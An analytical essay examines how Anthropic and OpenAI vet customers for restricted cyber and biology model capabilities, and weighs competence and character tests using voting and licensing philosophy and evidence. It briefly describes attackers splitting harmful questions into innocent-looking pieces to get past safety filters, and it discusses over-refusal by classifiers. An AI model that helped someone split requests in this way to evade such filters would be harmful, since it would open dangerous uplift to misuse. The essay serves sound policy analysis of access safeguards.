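# Can competence or character tests legitimately decide who may use dangerous AI capabilities?

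## How AI companies decide who may use restricted capabilities

The companies that build the most capable AI models require customers to apply for access to some of the models' abilities. Applicants have to supply evidence about who they are, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts. Checking this evidence before granting access is called vetting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, vets customers for cybersecurity work. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, vets them for cybersecurity and biology. Both companies rewrote their rules during 2026.

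A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause serious harm to others if misused. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a model named GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective enclosures, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. They also used the model to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an intruder gain higher privileges. A criminal with the same model and enough patience could have found the same flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just delayed another model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking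 abilities in safety testing.

In biology, the worry is that a model could help someone design or alter a pathogen. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) mentions an appeal by more than 100 scientists for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems.

### Why the wording of a request does not settle its purpose

Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both protection and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or an intruder who wants to break into a system that runs it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a virology question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise.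 The answer is useful both to someone designing a vaccine and to someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system.

A filter that reads only the text will turn away honest users (over-refusal) and help some dishonest ones (under-refusal). Attackers can exploit under-refusal by splitting a plainly harmful question into a series of innocent-looking ones. The rest of the conversation is weak evidence of who the user is, because the user wrote it too and can invent an employer or a research project in a sentence. Wybitul concludes that useful context has to come from something outside the chat that an attacker would find hard to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

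Access tiers, which are levels of permission with their own entry conditions and allowed uses, put that idea into practice. For ordinary users, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen traffic and block what looks risky. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work, and that it is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they catch. The developer loosens some of the safeguards for customers who qualify for a tier. The gatekeeper, meaning whoever sets or applies the conditions of access, then bases much of the judgement on the person rather than the request.

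### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Before October 2026, Anthropic ran two separate schemes. Through Project Glasswing, organisations that secure the most critical software could use Claude Mythos, which was not generally available. A Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access served other security professionals. On 6 October, the company replaced this arrangement with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms, which are summarised below.

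| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main uses allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it; research into the most severe techniques |
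| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers that person only | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification; a description of the work | The same, plus proof of a testing record | The same verification, plus authority to test such systems and an account of what Red Team Access does not permit |
| Background checks | Not on the list | The organisation attests to them | The organisation attests to them |
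| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. A red team is a group of people who do this for a living, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw.

Anthropic requires little of individual applicants. They need a paid plan, a description of their security work and a physical government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie taken by phone. Organisations must also provide their legal name, address and registration number.

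Applicants for Red Team Access must meet stricter requirements, which vary by type of applicant. A company with its own red team must prove that it runs a security programme, with either a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty scheme at least twelve months old. It must name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It can show the team's skill through testers who hold offensive security certificates such as OSCP or GPEN, through public work such as conference talks, or through a redacted report of an internal test.

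Anthropic's criteria require an established security firm to have only one proof in its own name. This can be an accreditation for testing, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams), or a recent credit for reporting a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A small firm with none of these must provide a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more testers with certificates, and a recent work document or client reference. An established firm can therefore qualify even if none of its staff has taken an exam, though Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

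Anthropic's Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. A company does not qualify just by running a power grid, since most operators do defensive work and Anthropic steers them to the lowest tier. Anthropic examines each application in depth with the US government.

As well as providing evidence, the organisation formally declares that it has security controls in place. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and the replacement of API keys (the credentials that let software call the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the authentication must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be acceptable. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant authentication, and adds company accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outbound network traffic, and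 background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Of these controls, the background check looks most like a judgement of character. Anthropic accepts the organisation's declaration that it has such checks, which leaves the employer to look into the tester's past.

Anthropic still monitors and restricts users after it approves them. Everyone in the programme must let the company retain data so that it can watch for misuse, and by default it wants human reviewers to be able to check automated safety flags. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for certain models may keep it for internal use. Anthropic forbids some acts in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Work for clients needs separate approval. In the two upper tiers, an administrator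 can add only members of the team named in the application.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, published in October 2026, also listed reasons why an organisation might not get in. These included doing most of its work outside defence, or having an identity and activities that Anthropic could not confirm. Anthropic also considered the applicant's legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it. It was more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capability might pass to other users or be put to other uses. A firm can't change its country's laws the way it can fix a missing certificate by sending its testers on a course. Anthropic had removed the list from the page by early December, though reviewers may still apply these reasons.

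### OpenAI's programmes for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company described it as an "identity and trust-based framework". Researchers who wanted more permissive models could ask to join a further, invitation-only programme. By June OpenAI had three levels: the general model GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised offensive testing. In August the company turned the vetted levels into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

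For offensive work, admission to the Red tier mattered far more than admission to Blue, which changed almost nothing. Blue removed the outer screening from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but kept the refusals OpenAI had trained into it. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company had trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own and leaves out the everyday defensive work for which the company recommends Blue.

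An individual applying for Blue today must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI also requires a hardened account with a physical security key before the applicant can begin the identity check. The service is not open in every region, and passing the check does not guarantee approval. Organisations answer questions about their cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last condition is unusual because an honest, skilled and harmless applicant could still lose out to somebody whose work protects more people.

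In August OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. Only organisations can now apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may hold it as an exception. OpenAI's strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. The limit on who can apply for Red matters more with each release, because Blue loosens refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, which keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. A gifted freelancer therefore has no ordinary route to the looser settings on those newest models, while an employee of an approved company does. Anthropic admits individuals to Defense Access, including its Mythos models, but allows only organisations to do the kinds of work most useful to an attacker.

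OpenAI built a separate family of models for biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States, and in September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. The launch terms required an organisation to do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have governance that could prevent misuse, and confine access to approved users in a secure environment. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form defined good governance as having channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who might misuse the model, and a named person accountable for safety. The person submitting the form also went through a government ID check.

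OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* currently divides access into two tiers. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research covers frontier biology, and its newest model is available to a limited set of approved organisations. Enterprise and business customers apply through their organisation, and laboratories at US universities can apply through their lead scientist under an academic plan. Approval of one lab does not extend to the rest of its university.

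OpenAI offers two further access routes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets terms for vetted organisations that want to use the company's general models for biology. These organisations must verify identity and affiliation and state a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also refer to insider-risk controls, with background checks "where appropriate", and require the customer to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to pay for access by developers who build defences against biological threats, and extends GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with public health missions. None of these terms include a separate application route for biologists working alone, outside any lab or company.

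### Two proposals from research

All these programmes approve a customer and then loosen a broad set of safeguards at once. Wybitul proposes narrower permissions, with each credential unlocking a category of output. Experts in a field would first sort its knowledge by risk. In the example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to produce an answer, the system identifies the answer's category and checks whether the user holds the matching credential. If not, it can refuse and tell the user which credential is missing. In doubtful cases, it can allow the answer and add logging or a further review.

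The argument for this design is strongest where a company already refuses requests. If the system requires a credential only for requests it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and gain a way to get access, and the danger need not grow as long as the credential is hard enough to get. Extending the checks to material that is now open is harder to justify, because people who have done nothing wrong would then have to identify themselves. For pathogen biology, Wybitul estimates that a badly calibrated system that required verification for every pathogen-related query would affect 0.85% of all queries. That small share may still include much of what a virologist asks in a working day.

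The credentials in the scheme also serve different purposes. An identity check, which costs under $2 a user, mainly deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators. A biosafety certificate shows that someone has official clearance to handle dangerous organisms, which is some evidence of training but little evidence of good intentions. Wybitul concedes that requiring such certificates could shut out legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue them, and that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance. The scheme is still a design, and nobody has yet tested the classification of outputs it depends on.

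Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort whole AI systems instead of single answers. Their lowest tier, for learning, holds deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously. The middle tier, for exploration, serves research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as the systems grow more capable. The frontier tier is open only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need, under full logging. To place a system, an assessor rates it from 1 to 3 on capability, on autonomy, on the consequences of failure in its field, and on its declared use and safety record. The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

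T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage/safety)

Taking the maximum prevents a developer from lowering the tier by labelling a powerful system educational. A model sold as a classroom aid would still go to the frontier tier if it could act on its own for long periods. Toh and Jain also set an upper limit on how widely a developer may share a system, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). The limit may never rise as capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, and may never fall as demonstrated safety improves. They define it as the widest sharing that keeps the expected risk within a regulator's tolerance, taking into account that wider sharing leaves less control over how people use the system. They do not specify how to calculate the risk or the strength of control, or what the tolerance should be, so the mathematics determines the direction in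 which access should change but not the amount.

Their main departure from current practice is that they want regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and govern access. Today Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules. They say much less about how a regulating body should tell a trustworthy organisation from an untrustworthy one, and they accept that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands.

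### Five kinds of criterion

The conditions in all these programmes and proposals fall into five kinds, according to what the gatekeeper is trying to find out.

| Kind | The gatekeeper's question | Examples from Anthropic | Examples from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is the applicant? | Photo ID, selfie, business registration number | Identity check for individuals, organisational verification for GPT-Rosalind |
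| Competence | Can the applicant do the work? | Certificates, CVE credits, conference talks, redacted test reports | Information about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities |
| Character | Will the applicant refrain from harm? | The employer's background checks, a client reference | Insider-risk controls, background checks where appropriate |
| Purpose | What is the access for? | A description of the work, advance authorisation of each test | A defensive use, or research that fits the institution's mission |
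| Affiliation or nationality | To whom does the applicant answer, and where? | Organisations only in the two upper tiers; in October 2026, the legal environment and the type of customer served | Organisations only for Red, regional limits, an academic plan for US universities |

The table omits security controls such as hardware keys. They make it harder for a thief to use an approved account, but the gatekeeper learns little from them about the account holder.

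In practice the kinds overlap, sometimes within a single document. A CVE credit shows that a firm can find a flaw, and it is also modest evidence of character because the firm reported what it found at least once. A client reference may vouch for both skill and honesty. Affiliation is often used as a proxy for character, because a company that admits only organisations is relying on an employer to hire carefully, supervise its staff and answer for them if something goes wrong. Purpose is the easiest of the five to invent, so both companies pair the applicant's own account of the work with something they can check or monitor.

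None of these programmes sets its own examination. The nearest thing is the offensive security certificate, which an outside body awards by examination, and in most cases Anthropic accepts other evidence instead. A competence test requires people to show knowledge or skill, whether through an examination, a certificate or a record of past work, and AI companies rely heavily on past work. This favours people who already have careers over capable newcomers, who could pass an examination on their first day but have no client references and have never been credited with finding a flaw.

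A criterion may keep attackers out and still be unfair to the honest people who fail it. It therefore has to be legitimate as well as useful, meaning that it is morally permissible to impose on everyone affected, including the people refused. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about voting. In an epistocracy, legal political power depends partly on knowledge or competence. For instance, only citizens who pass a test might be allowed to vote. Votes and exploits are very different, but both give a person some power over people who never agreed to it. Defenders of epistocracy hold that this is a reason to demand competence. Their critics ask who would write the test, whom it would exclude, and what justification the excluded would have reason to accept. An applicant whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away could ask the same questions.

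## The argument for requiring competence

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the political philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues that citizens should have to show some political competence before they may vote. He begins by imagining three juries in criminal trials. The ignorant jury convicts without paying attention to the evidence. The irrational jury follows some of the evidence but decides by wishful thinking and conspiracy theories. The morally unreasonable jury consists of Christians who convict the defendant for being a Muslim. All three later admit how they reached their verdict. Brennan holds that even a guilty defendant would have no duty to accept such a verdict, and that a government would act unjustly if it knowingly enforced it, because the fault lies in how the jurors decided.

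Brennan generalises these cases into the competence principle. Under this principle, it is unjust to use force or threats to take away citizens' life, liberty or property, or to significantly change their prospects in life, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The same applies to a decision that a body makes in an incompetent and morally unreasonable way. For example, it would be unjust to punish a defendant whose jury ignored the trial, even if the same jurors were careful in every other case.

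The principle rests on the claim that it is unjust to expose people to undue danger. Brennan compares the bad jury to a doctor who asks a witchdoctor what to prescribe for bronchitis. The witchdoctor reads the name of a drug in alphabet soup. It may be the right drug, but the doctor has still wronged the patient by choosing it so unreliably.

Government decisions, like jury verdicts, can ruin lives, and people can't walk away from them. Judges and police officers already need qualifications. Voters choose who holds the highest offices, so Brennan argues that they should have to be competent too. He imagines electorates with the same three faults as the juries: the majority picks a candidate at random, votes on wishful thinking and disreputable social theories, or prefers a white candidate to a black one out of racism. Children, resident foreigners and the outvoted minority then have to live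 under the result. Brennan proposes an exam for voters, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates.

One objection is that a single vote almost never changes an election. Brennan answers that the right to vote is still a share of authority over other people. He adds that discovering racists on a jury would discredit its verdict even if the other jurors were reasonable. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that reasonable people could object to any exam, and claims only that letting everyone vote is worse.

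The argument holds that incompetence is a reason to withhold power, even though expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. Applied to AI, this would support denying dangerous applicants access, but it gives no reason to prefer the most accomplished of the safe ones. OpenAI may prefer such applicants when it weighs their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem.

### Mill's extra votes

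Mill proposed an older version of the idea in the nineteenth century. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he argued that nearly every adult should have a vote and that better educated people should have more than one. He would have accepted as evidence a university degree, membership of a profession with a serious entrance exam, or success in a skilled occupation for some period, perhaps three years. He held that the extra votes must never allow the educated class to outvote everyone else. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues, against several other interpreters, that Mill meant the arrangement to be permanent.

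Access tiers are closer to Mill's scheme than to Brennan's. An applicant Anthropic turns down for Red Team Access can still use the general models, much as Mill's labourer still has one vote. But the AI companies do not meet one of Mill's conditions. Because occupation is only a rough guide to ability, Mill wanted voluntary examinations where even the poorest person could prove they were more able than their job suggested. He thought it unjust to grant a privilege on general presumptions and then refuse it to someone who offers direct proof. A brilliant tester who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access, even with exam results that prove their ability.

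### LaFollette's case for licences

Mill limited the argument to joint concerns and excluded matters of private right. Most uses of an AI model are private conduct, so a theory of licensing fits them better than a theory of voting. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette offers one in *Licensing Parents* (1980). He asks why societies license drivers, doctors and pharmacists, and finds the same two reasons in each case. The activity can harm other people, and doing it safely takes competence. He argues that these reasons make regulation desirable in theory, and that if there is also a reliable way to tell who is competent, the state ought, all things considered, to require a licence.

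LaFollette then argues that raising children meets all these conditions, and that the state should license parents. Few readers accept that conclusion, but the reasoning about imperfect tests is useful even if one rejects it. A driving test may fail a competent driver who freezes and pass a bad one who gets lucky. LaFollette accepts such mistakes as long as they are not too common, and would stop licensing an activity if the test were bad enough. The test should be extremely accurate when the possible harm is small and the restriction heavy, but it can be much less reliable when the harm could be enormous and the restriction is light.

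LaFollette wants to exclude only very bad parents, since nobody knows how to rank good parents against slightly better ones. Even so, denying someone a licence restrains a person who has done nothing wrong, based on a prediction about what they would do. LaFollette thinks this is acceptable when the restraint is minor compared with the harm it is meant to prevent and people who fail can reapply easily and often.

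### Four premises for AI access

These arguments can be combined into one about AI:

1. Using a dangerous capability imposes a serious risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. Some trait of the user lowers that risk.
3. A test detects the trait well enough.
4. The protection outweighs the cost to the people whom the test turns away.

If all four hold, a gatekeeper may require the test.

Drivers fit the first premise well, since a pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a learner. Surgeons fit it less well. A patient consents to the operation, and the licence exists mainly because the patient cannot judge the surgeon's skill. A locksmith's customer also consents, but the neighbours have not agreed to a stranger knowing how to open their lock. Penetration testers have the system owner's permission, but a test that brings down a hospital's computers harms patients who gave none.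 Someone who uses an AI model to find an unknown flaw in a popular browser gains some power over everyone who runs that browser, without their agreement.

Brennan's principle also fits AI badly here because it concerns decisions that people have to obey. Someone who uses a model to break into a company makes no decision on the company's behalf, and no court will enforce what the intruder did. The victim may resist, call the police and sue. The claim that nobody may expose others to undue risk still applies, but on its own it supports less. People cycle and light barbecues without sitting an exam, although both impose small risks on others. While the defendant in Brennan's trial does not have to show that a better jury would be worth the expense, someone who wants to restrict access to an AI model has to show that the benefits of the restriction outweigh its drawbacks, which is why the argument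 needs its fourth premise.

The principle would apply more directly to a government that decided by law who may use a capability. Its officials could change an applicant's prospects by force, and the applicant could demand that the officials be competent to judge the application.

### Accidents and misuse

The second premise, that some trait of the user lowers the risk, is easy to accept for drivers. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* attributes about 76–94% of young drivers' crashes to errors that come from lack of skill and experience, and hardly anyone wants to crash. Similarly, few surgeons want to harm a patient. The premise is doubtful for locksmiths. An unskilled locksmith may ruin a door, but the neighbours are more worried about burglary, and a course in opening locks makes a dishonest student a better burglar. Penetration testing carries risks of both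 accidents and deliberate misuse. Training makes a tester less likely to crash the client's system or stray into somebody else's, but it also teaches a thief how to break in.

So competence lowers the risk of accidents but can increase the harm a malicious person could do. The table shows how a competence test would treat four kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Main danger if admitted | Result of a competence test |
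|---|---|---|
| Skilled and well-meaning | An occasional accident | Admitted |
| Unskilled and well-meaning | Damage to a live system, or an exploit that leaks | Refused |
| Unskilled and malicious | Attacks that were out of reach without the model | Refused, at least until trained |
| Skilled and malicious | Faster or more numerous attacks | Admitted |

The strongest argument for using a competence test against misuse is that it would exclude malicious applicants who lack the skill to build an attack alone. Access might help these applicants most, because a strong model supplies skill that its user lacks. The test would exclude them even though the gatekeeper learns nothing about their motives.

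How much a competence requirement achieves depends on how much AI helps beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice without penetration testing experience through capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. AI made the contests easier to enter and seemed to help the novice choose a strategy faster. It seemed to help less in laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices tried to grow cells, clone DNA and produce a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three steps, compared with five of the 76 without it.

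Too few people in the trial succeeded to rule out a large effect in either direction. AI could plausibly have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Among those who stayed to the end, 80% of the AI group managed the cell culture, compared with 63% of the others. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The trial suggests that manual skill was still a barrier then, so a competence test for biology would have excluded some people who were unlikely to succeed anyway.

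A defender of competence tests might add that skilled attackers gain little from AI because they are already good. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives this some support. Experts consulted for the paper considered how much AI would help an already competent group gain a first foothold in a target's network. The group's high baseline, 60%, left limited room for improvement, but the experts still expected useful help with debugging exploits and adapting known attacks. They disagreed about the most capable models. Some expected technical depth to bring substantial gains, while others thought the target's defences and the attackers' existing skill would keep the gains small.

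Even if the more cautious experts are right, skilled applicants with malicious intent remain a problem. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* describes a conspiracy among three men who worked in cybersecurity. In 2023 Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino attacked several American organisations with BlackCat, a program that locks victims' data until they pay. The men agreed to give its operators a fifth of every ransom and took about $1.2 million from one victim. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison.

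Martino's job was to negotiate with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, he was also selling the gang confidential details of how much his employer's clients were willing to concede. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July 2026. We can't tell from three criminals how common such people are among security professionals. But a skill test would not have identified them, and anyone judging them on experience would have counted their jobs in their favour.

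Brennan's proposed voter exam has the same gap, because it would cover only social science and facts about the candidates, while his competence principle rules out morally unreasonable jurors as well as ignorant ones. The jurors who convicted a man for his religion could get full marks on such an exam. LaFollette defines competence more widely, to include temperament and emotional stability, but admits that licensing tests may miss traits such as a sense of responsibility.

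A long professional record might still discourage misuse, because the person has a career to lose. But that would be equally true of someone only moderately skilled, so it is a reason to treat the record as evidence of character. For preventing misuse, what matters is whether someone will refrain from doing harm, which a competence test does not measure.

### Whether licensing tests make people safer

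Even for accidents, the third premise needs evidence that tests pick out safer people. The evidence is strongest in medicine. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%. They called this the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health.

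Doctors with higher licensing exam scores also tend to have fewer patients die. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked the scores of 1,744 doctors on the US medical licensing exam to the records of 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient would die in hospital. Since 2.7% of the patients died, this comes to one or two fewer deaths per thousand patients. The study was done within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that the exam works. It also compared high and low scorers among doctors already in practice, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the pass mark prevents. Board certification, a further qualification, had no significant link with deaths after adjustment for other factors.

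The case for certification looks somewhat better in Japanese surgery. *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* reports that 1.7% of patients died from oesophageal surgery when a board-certified specialist was involved and 2.2% when one was not, though the certified surgeons may also have worked in better hospitals. In liver and pancreas surgery, *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* found lower mortality among certified surgeons' patients. But the adjusted odds of a patient dying under an uncertified surgeon fell by a third between 2014 and 2020, so something other than being certified improved those surgeons' results.

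Outside medicine the results are weaker. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares licensed with unlicensed drivers around New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston, where the licence requirement ended in May 2017. Because Uber sends whichever driver is nearby, passengers are assigned to drivers almost at random. The study found no consistent evidence that licensing improved passengers' ratings or driving. Houston's new drivers matched the previously licensed ones on both measures, despite being very different in age and experience. The licence had involved a fingerprint background check (Hicks, 2022, *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*), so the result is also some evidence against a weak character check.

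*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) found that stricter licensing of home improvement work was associated with higher prices, less competition and no gain in customer satisfaction. But customer satisfaction is a poor guide to rare disasters, since a homeowner may be happy with an electrician whose wiring catches fire years later. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing and would gain from claiming stronger evidence, acknowledges in *Evidence Is Scarce That Licensing Improves Quality or Safety* that little research looks directly at health and safety.

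Graduated driver licensing, which may seem the best example of a successful test, works mainly by delaying and restricting driving rather than by testing drivers. New drivers hold a learner's permit and then a restricted licence, which may limit night driving, before they get a full one. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared US states from 1996 to 2007. Laws that the researchers rated good were associated with 30% fewer fatal crashes per head among 15- to 17-year-olds than laws they rated poor. Public Health Law Research's *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* summarises a review of 34 studies, which found a median fall of 15.5% in crash rates among 16-year-olds. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* attributes the benefit mainly to later licences and fewer opportunities to crash.

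If restrictions are what prevent crashes among new drivers, some of the danger may return when they end. HealthDay's *Driving Restrictions Help Prevent Deadly Crashes Among 16-Year-Olds* (2011) describes a study in which the strongest laws were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but slightly more among 18-year-olds. New Jersey applies its restrictions to all new drivers under 21, and crashes fell among 18-year-olds there too, according to IIHS, an American road safety institute. Skill seems to matter as well. Ohio requires professional lessons behind the whel for drivers under 18, and *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* notes that these drivers crashed less in their first months than people who got their licence at 18 without such lessons. The two groups differ in other ways, and the same work sets out a randomised trial to isolate the effect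 of the training.

The closest AI counterpart of a restricted licence is an access tier that limits what an approved user may do. The driving evidence supports such limits, and gradual promotion between tiers, more than it supports an entrance exam. None of these studies measured deliberate harm, so they don't show whether a person who passes a test is any less likely to abuse what the licence permits.

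### What security credentials show

A security certificate such as OSCP shows that its holder could break into practice systems under exam conditions. The exam tests technique reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence of the judgement that prevents accidents, such as knowing when to stop or noticing that a server doesn't belong to the client.

Anthropic asks applicants to support their certificates with links to a public registry or the issuer's page, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These checks establish that a certificate is real, but not what it predicts. The person using the model may also not be the one who holds the certificate, since a small testing firm can meet the staffing condition for Red Team Access with two certified testers, and the tier allows up to 75 approved users.

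A vulnerability credit comes from real work, but Anthropic accepts a recent credit in the firm's name, which a single employee may have earned. Strong models also make credits easier to get. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find hundreds of flaws in one operating system, so a credit may increasingly reflect access to a good model. Firms that already have such access would then find it easiest to qualify.

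*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty with professional credentials. They certify human judgement, and it is unclear what they certify when a machine supplied the substance of the work. The proposed remedies include credentials for particular AI-assisted ways of working, and credentials that make holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Either would suit restricted models better than a general certificate. An exam for penetration testers who use AI could give candidates a model's plan of attack containing a mistake, and test whether they notice it before the plan disables a simulated hospital's systems. The exam would still not test whether candidates are honest.

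### The cost of turning people away

The fourth premise, that the protection outweighs the burden, depends partly on what people lose when they fail. Someone without a driving licence may be unable to get to work. If Anthropic refuses an applicant, they can still use the general models and any lower tier Anthropic has approved them for. They may also apply again after seven days, which meets LaFollette's demand for easy reapplication. A refusal can still seriously hurt a small testing firm whose larger competitors have the better model and can do the same job faster.

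Refusing competent people can also harm strangers. If a gatekeeper turns away a capable defender, the flaws that person would have found stay open for an attacker to find. Similarly, patients wait longer when a licensing board turns away a competent surgeon. A gatekeeper therefore can't justify a strict test only by citing the people it protects from misuse, because the test also leaves some of them less well defended.

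Toh and Jain warn against two opposite mistakes: giving everyone unrestricted access to each new capability, and locking down low-risk systems out of worry about the most powerful ones. LaFollette's sliding standard helps avoid both. It allows a fairly crude test for the most dangerous capabilities, provided that the burden on applicants is light, but a test of skill under this standard still does not test intentions. The argument from accidents justifies asking for proof of skill before someone attacks a live power grid, even with permission. It is much weaker for an analyst who wants to study a malware sample on an isolated machine, and Anthropic does not ask for a certificate for such work.

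## Whether refusing access is like refusing a vote

A test may make people safer and still be the wrong way to decide who holds power. Critics of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, have argued this about voting for decades. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), a paper on who should choose the values built into AI systems, sorts their objections into two groups. Instrumental objections concern results, such as deeper inequality. Non-instrumental objections concern wrongs such as domination, which would remain even if the results were good.

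Whether either kind applies to AI depends on who has power over whom. A voter has some power over other citizens, is subject to theirs, and helps choose the politicians who write the election rules. With restricted AI models, each of these relations is between different parties. The gatekeeper has power over the applicant, because it can withhold something the applicant needs. The approved user has power over third parties, such as everyone who runs software the user can now break. The public may or may not have power over the gatekeeper. An objection that defeats a voter exam might apply to only one of these relations.

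### What a vote and a tool give their holders

A single vote has almost no effect on the result, but Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* counts it as 1/n of the total political authority in an electorate of n people. Access to an AI model is nearly the opposite, because a penetration tester approved by Anthropic can do a great deal with the model while acting alone, but nobody has to obey the tester because of that approval.

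Refusing someone access therefore does a different kind of harm from refusing them a vote. A citizen who is refused a vote loses standing as an equal, but almost no influence on the result. A hospital security engineer who is refused a model keeps that standing, but loses a way to find vulnerabilities before an intruder does. The theory that disenfranchisement is wrong because it demeans people does not account for most of the engineer's loss.

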